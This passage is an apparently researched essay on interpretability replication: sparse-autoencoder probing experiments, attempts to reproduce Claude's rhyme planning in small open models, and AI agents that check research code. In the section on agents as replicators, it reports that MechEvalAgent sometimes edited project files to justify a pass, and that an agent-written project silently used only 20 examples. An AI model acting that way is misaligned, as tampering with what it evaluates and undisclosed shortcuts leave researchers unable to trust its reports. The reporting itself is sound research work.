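The method measures how far the predictions move when the probe is fitted to the reconstruction *X̂* instead:

distortion = ‖*K*(*X*)*y* − *K*(*X̂*)*y*‖²

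The new autoencoder minimises this distortion, averaged over many random targets, as well as the usual reconstruction error. To test the new penalty, Deshpande trained autoencoders in pairs, one with the penalty and one without. The two had the same design and initial parameters, and received the same training data in the same order. In three pairs for GPT-2, the penalty reduced the distortion by 10.6%, 11.4% and 10.8%, with almost no change in reconstruction error.

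Deshpande used a separate pair of autoencoders for Pythia-160M, another small language model, to test whether this made individual concepts easier to find. Their reconstruction errors differed by 0.3%, and their average numbers of active features by about 0.03%. Deshpande trained probes on 113 labelled tasks, with each probe limited to five features, and repeated the training with ten random seeds.

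Some of the tasks were closely related, so Deshpande grouped them into 60 families and resampled whole families to calculate the confidence interval, as METR does with its tasks.

The new autoencoder did not improve on the standard one. Its average AUROC was 0.0039 lower, with a 95% interval from 0.0012 to 0.0069 lower, which is a small but statistically significant difference for this pair. The drop was not consistent across subjects, as the new autoencoder did better in 29 of the 60 families. Probes that used all the features showed almost no difference between the two.

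The average was negative for all ten probe seeds, but all the probes used the same two autoencoders, so these results can't show how much the difference would vary between trained pairs. The GPT-2 pairs suggest that it could vary substantially, as the new autoencoders lowered accuracy by 2.4, 0.9 and 1.5 points on a test of completing sentences with the correct name. Deshpande trained no more Pythia pairs because the first showed no improvement.

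The experiment does not address whether SAE probes are better than ordinary ones, because both members of the pair are sparse autoencoders.

### Whether classification is the right test

When researchers have already chosen a label to detect, the evidence favours starting with an ordinary probe. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) reports a similar result for detecting whether a model recognises that a question is answerable. Ordinary probes did better than SAE features on the kind of data the probes were trained on, and the SAE features transferred inconsistently to other kinds.

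Better dictionaries could change this. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs from 2023 and 2024 and found a slight improvement over time that was not statistically significant. *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that matched an established set of dictionaries on probing after about 6 million training tokens instead of 8 billion. The method did better with more training, but it was compared only with other ways of learning a dictionary, so the gain does not establish an advantage over ordinary probes.

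Defenders of sparse autoencoders argue that classification is the wrong test. An ordinary probe needs labels for a concept chosen in advance, whereas a sparse autoencoder can suggest concepts that nobody thought to label, and researchers can reuse it for many questions. Lamsiyah and colleagues accept this argument in part. They recommend a well-tuned ordinary probe when the label is known and see a stronger case for sparse autoencoders in exploration. For explaining a particular computation, they suggest considering alternatives such as individual neurons or transcoders, which imitate what a component of the model does.

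Kantamneni and colleagues also acknowledge that even a dictionary of a model's true concepts might improve probing only slightly. Their negative result is therefore weak evidence that the features are wrong, but it is stronger evidence against training a dictionary to improve classification.

Their study includes two small discoveries. A feature that responded mostly to punctuation could separate human writing from ChatGPT's with an AUROC of 0.82, which led the team to notice that the ChatGPT texts in the dataset more often ended in a full stop. Another feature, which responded to ungrammatical text, pointed to errors in a well-known grammar dataset. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of a sample of its labels, although an earlier check by people had found 13% disagreement.

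The grammar feature was more accurate than the ordinary probe on the examples that the language models flagged as mislabelled. But the two had about the same accuracy over all examples, so the feature must have done worse on the correctly labelled ones, which makes this result weaker support for the feature than it seems.

Using autoencoders for exploration can also lead to errors. One feature's automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors", but the feature identified Italian places with an AUROC of 0.989. Kantamneni and colleagues also cite work by Heap and colleagues in which autoencoders trained on random, untrained models produced features that looked interpretable. A plausible description therefore does not show that a feature represents something the model has learned.

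The team used sparse autoencoder features to find the two dataset problems, then found that an ordinary probe could also reveal both. They already knew what to look for, so this does not show whether someone starting with an ordinary probe would have noticed the problems. A fairer test would give separate groups of researchers the same datasets with hidden faults, let each group use only one tool, and count the faults each group found in the same time.

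## Rhyme planning: reproducing a behaviour without its mechanism

A language model writes one token at a time, so it could choose a rhyme when it reaches the end of a line or prepare one before it begins the line. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku prepares its rhymes in advance. Jacopin (September 2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tried the main experiment on small open models. The resulting graphs had the same shape as the original but did not show planning.

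### The original finding

Lindsey and colleagues used a transcoder. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but takes the input *h* of one of the model's MLP blocks, which process each token separately, and predicts the block's output:

*z* = *f*(*W*ₑ*h* + *b*ₑ), output ≈ *W*_d *z* + *b*_d

Here *W*ₑ and *b*ₑ belong to the encoder, and *W*_d and *b*_d belong to the decoder. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature can also add to the outputs of later layers. Anthropic's cross-layer transcoder had 30 million features.

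The prompt contained the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Before Haiku wrote this second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the newline token. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed both features and added a "green" feature from another poem, at each prompt token in turn. This changed the final word's probability only when done at the newline.

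The features also affected the words leading up to the rhyme. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, Haiku replaced the words before the rhyme with ones that suited "habit". In a random sample of 25 poems, adding a feature for "rabbit" or "green" made the line end with that word in 70% of cases.

The team found planned words in only about half the poems they examined. Claude Haiku may not always plan, or the transcoder may have lacked the right features. The scoring rule behind the 70% is also unclear, because one of the published successes for "rabbit" ends in "hare".

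### The same curve in a different place

As with concept injection, outsiders cannot run the experiment on Claude itself. Jacopin tested seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme, using four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters and six public cross-layer transcoders. The prompts were four-line poems that stopped just before the last word. In one, the third line ended in "about" and the fourth began "And found a hidden passage". Jacopin suppressed features for words that rhyme with "about" and added a feature for "around", at every position in the prompt and at eight strengths.

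| Model and transcoder | Probability of the added word before | Highest probability after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, 426,000 features | Below 0.000001 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 524,000 features | About 0.000001 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 16,000 features per layer | Below 0.000001 | 0.009 |
| Four other Qwen3 combinations | Below 0.000001 | At most 0.000005 |

As in the original, each graph was flat except for a single peak, but the peak was at the last token of the prompt in six combinations and one token earlier in the seventh. Jacopin also re-analysed 444 older pairings of a prompt with an added feature. All 247 clear effects were at the last token, and none was at a newline.

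A peak at the newline is evidence of planning because a change made there has to persist through several words before it affects the rhyme. A change at the last token can make one word more likely to come next, whether or not the model planned it. Jacopin described an earlier set of these graphs as replicating the original graph, but now claims to have reproduced only its shape.

Random features also had their largest effect at the last token, where they raised the probability of their own associated words. On Gemma, though, no random feature raised its word's probability above 0.000004, compared with 0.48 for the chosen feature. The effect therefore peaks where any added feature most directly influences the next word, and the height of the peak depends on the feature.

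### Letting the model write the whole line

When a prompt stops just before the rhyme, the model has nothing to plan, so Jacopin also ended the prompt at the newline after the third line, changed the features there and let the model write the fourth line. This produced 8,640 lines from four combinations of model and transcoder.

The intervention strongly affected the next word. With the 426,000-feature transcoder, "around" became the first word in 703 of Gemma's 720 lines, compared with none without it. But only 15 lines (2%) ended in "around", compared with 4 without the intervention. The original experiment had a success rate of 70%. The number of lines ending in any word from the same rhyme group rose from 21 to 38, mostly because more ended in "around" itself.

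Jacopin then excluded every line that contained "around". Of the 715 lines left in the baseline, 17 had the new rhyme, while none of the 17 lines left under the intervention did. Jacopin interprets this as the intervention removing rhymes that Gemma would otherwise have produced. But at the baseline rate, 17 lines would contain only 0.4 such rhymes on average, so finding none is weak evidence.

All these tests depend on choosing the right features. Activation patching avoids that problem by copying a model's activations from one run into another. Jacopin used pairs of poems whose first three lines differed only in the last word of the third, which set a different rhyme for each poem. Jacopin then copied the newline's activations, at every layer, from one poem into the other. The fourth line had the source poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 cases, compared with 4 without patching (p = 0.12). The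 test could have detected a success rate of about 1.4%.

As a null test, Jacopin copied each poem's activations into itself, and nothing changed. Patching between different poems had some effect. The new line opened with the other poem's rhyme word 33 times, compared with 4 without patching. However, only Gemma rhymed often enough on these poems for the test to work.

### Whether small models plan

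Patching the newline leaves the last word of the third line in place, so the model can still attend to it when producing a rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, found that the larger Qwen3 models similarly attend to the end of a couplet's first line and retrieve its rhyme sound when they are near the end of the second.

Hanna and Ameisen count a behaviour as full planning only if a representation of the future word causes the model to write that word and also shapes the words before it. Changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line made the models with 8 and 14 billion parameters switch to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the models did not choose the preceding words to set up that rhyme. With the intervention on, they produced the new rhyme about as often after words written without the intervention as after words written under it.

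The 14-billion-parameter model did plan on a simpler task. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", it chose "an" because features for "accountant" were already active. The smallest models always chose "a". *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports a similar trend for rhymes in Gemma 3. Probes predicted the coming rhyme better from the newline than from the first token of the new line, and this advantage grew from 0.11 in the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.38 in the 27-billion-parameter model. However, a probe shows only that the information is present, and the model may not use it.

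Jacopin's models may therefore be too small to plan rhymes. The 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model responded more strongly than the 1.7-billion-parameter one, but both effects were too small to change the text, so the difference is weak evidence against a trend with model size.

The transcoders or the search for features may also have missed a plan. Lindsey and colleagues started from the word "rabbit" and traced back to the features that contributed to it. Jacopin lacked the software to do this with the public transcoders and instead looked for features whose decoders promote rhyming words. These were no more common among the features active at newlines than among those active in the middle of lines, but a plan could use features that promote no particular word. The patching result makes a missed plan less likely for Gemma 2 2B but is not evidence about the other models.

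Later work from Anthropic supports the original finding in a larger model. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a tool that describes activations in ordinary language. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* reports descriptions indicating that Claude Opus 4.6 planned "rabbit" in advance, and a blog post, *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, places this planning at the newline. But the couplet came from the 2025 study, so Opus 4.6 may have seen it in training. The tool's descriptions can also be wrong. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a version started from implausible descriptions reconstructed activations almost as accurately as versions with a plausible start, yet 99.3% of its statements were implausible.

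### Settings a replicator has to guess

Even with access to Haiku, Jacopin could not have matched the original protocol from the published account. It gives no strengths for the rhyme interventions and no baseline probabilities, and its graphs are interactive figures without numerical values. Jacopin's results show how much such choices matter:

| Choice | One result | Another result |
|---|---|---|
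| Best strength | 1 for one Qwen3-0.6B combination | 25 for Gemma and Llama |
| Feature to add to Qwen3-0.6B | Probability rises 3.5-fold | Probability rises 33,860-fold |
| Rule for ranking features on Llama | Probability rises by 0.0000006 | Probability rises by 0.87 to 0.92 |

Someone who used only the first ranking rule would have reported no effect on Llama. On Gemma, an automatic ranking found no effective features, although features chosen by hand raised the target word's probability to 0.46.

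Trying many settings creates the opposite risk, because the best result may be partly due to chance. Each of Jacopin's main tests covered 160 to 256 combinations of position and strength. On Gemma and Llama, the gap between real and random features is too large for this to explain. With the best Qwen3 combination, however, the chosen feature reached only four times the probability of the best random one, so Jacopin does not count this as a specific effect. One 33,860-fold increase raised the probability to only 0.9%.

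Using the same published setting for every model doesn't guarantee a matched protocol either. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) changed rhymes in many models by adding a vector to their activations, without a transcoder. Jacopin tried this method on three models. With the paper's multiplier of 1.5, Llama 3.2 3B's rhyme rate fell from 60% to 30%, as Maar and colleagues had reported. But the vector for Gemma 2 2B was 29 times as long as the one for Llama 3.2 1B, so the same multiplier made a far larger change. Gemma's rhyme rate rose instead of falling, by 20 points at a multiplier of 1.0.

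Hanna and Ameisen report that they multiplied the original rhyme features by −3 and the new ones by 7, values they found by manual search. Others can repeat the experiment with these settings, but should use new couplets to check that the search did not fit the settings to the original couplets.

Software faults can also change results without an error message. Jacopin's earlier code read activations after an MLP block when the transcoder needed the ones before it. As a result, three rhyme features appeared active at the last token, with values of 0.98, 0.25 and 0.36, when all three should have been zero. Tests of the decoder missed the fault because the decoder itself worked. Jacopin found it by checking whether the transcoder could reconstruct the block's output. The transcoder could do so with the correct input, but did worse than predicting zero with the wrong one.

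In another case, the program measured the probability of "self" instead of "myself" because it split the word incorrectly. A software update also lowered one main result from 0.777 to 0.687, although the model was the same.

### AI agents as replicators

Rerunning code to find such faults takes time, and AI agents can do some of the work. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) present MechEvalAgent, which runs an interpretability project's code, repeats its experiments without seeing its report, and completes a pass-or-fail checklist. They tested it in February 2026 on 30 projects, 20 by AI agents and 10 by people.

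One agent-written project studied how a model predicts acronyms. It reported a correlation of 0.66, but MechEvalAgent got 0.72 in all three runs. The project's code used only the first 20 examples, which the project didn't disclose, while MechEvalAgent followed the instructions and used the full set. The difference is 9% of the original value, which exceeds the checklist's 5% limit, so the result failed the check.

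A single percentage cutoff is a poor way to decide such cases. If the metric is an ordinary correlation across 20 independent examples, the 95% interval around 0.66 runs from about 0.31 to 0.85, so 0.72 on a larger sample is unsurprising. If MechEvalAgent had used the same 20 examples, it should have got 0.66, apart from rounding. The real fault was the undisclosed choice of examples, which would have been just as serious if the full set had given 0.67.

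Whether a score passes a percentage rule also depends on how researchers express it. If accuracy falls from 95% to 91%, the relative change is about 4%, which passes. The same change raises the error rate from 5% to 9%, a relative increase of 80%, which fails. A better rule would require almost identical numbers when the code, data and random choices are identical, and an equivalence test when the samples are new.

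To check MechEvalAgent, three of the study's authors completed the same checklists, with one person assessing each project. They agreed with MechEvalAgent on more than 80% of items. MechEvalAgent found 67 of the 87 failures they found and reported 51 more, including the acronym result. When it could not run the code, average agreement fell to about 45%.

These checks have limits. The same people rated MechEvalAgent's explanations highly, but no independent group confirmed the 51 additional failures. A project failed an item if any of three runs failed it, which makes false alarms more likely. In early tests, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass, so Bai and colleagues restricted its access. More than 90% of projects failed at least one reproducibility item, but some items covered minor problems such as repeated code, so a failure does not necessarily mean that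 a project's findings were wrong.

*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, August 2026) set a harder task. Its system, also called Mechanist, was given claims from 16 interpretability papers but not the papers or their code, and had to design its own tests. Claude Code and an earlier system called AI Scientist did the same. When a test required changing a model's activations, Mechanist chose the strength of the change using separate data, whereas Claude Code used a fixed value.

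Three human experts and two language models scored all 48 attempts using the same criteria, and both groups ranked Mechanist first overall. The experts gave it average scores of 83% to 92% for its use of data, design, execution and analysis. These scores measure the quality of the experiments, not the share of claims that held up. One criterion was whether the system's result agreed with the original paper or the system gave a plausible reason for the difference, so a system that wrongly confirmed a claim had no difference to explain. Including claims already known to be false would test whether the systems can reject them.

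### Where a mechanism should recur

A failed replication in another model counts against a claim only if the claim should apply to that model. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists five ways in which two models' mechanisms can correspond:

- They do the same job.
- They are in similar places in the network.
- They form at similar points in training.
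- They connect to other components in similar ways.
- They have a similar geometry in the model's parameters or activations.

Trott tested two of these on attention heads, components that move information between tokens. Trott looked for heads that attend to the previous token in four sizes of Pythia model, with nine training runs of each size. The heads formed at about the same time in every run, after roughly 2 billion tokens of training, but often in different layers. In the larger models, they formed somewhat earlier and became stronger. Trott measured only which tokens the heads attended to, not whether the heads affected the models' predictions.

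Attending to the previous token is simple and helps with almost any text, so many models should learn to do it. Planning a rhyme is more complicated and helps mainly with verse. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn to plan only after they have exhausted simpler ways to improve their predictions. Rhyme planning therefore seems more likely in large models than in ones with 1 or 2 billion parameters.

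Even a large model might not store the plan at the newline. Trott's results concern layers, not positions in the text, but similar caution seems sensible. A replication should test every token before the new line begins and check whether a change at any of them alters both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. Jacopin proposes looking for the smallest model that reproduces the whole original result, including the planned-word features at the newline. Activation patching could narrow the search, since it works on open models that have no transcoder.
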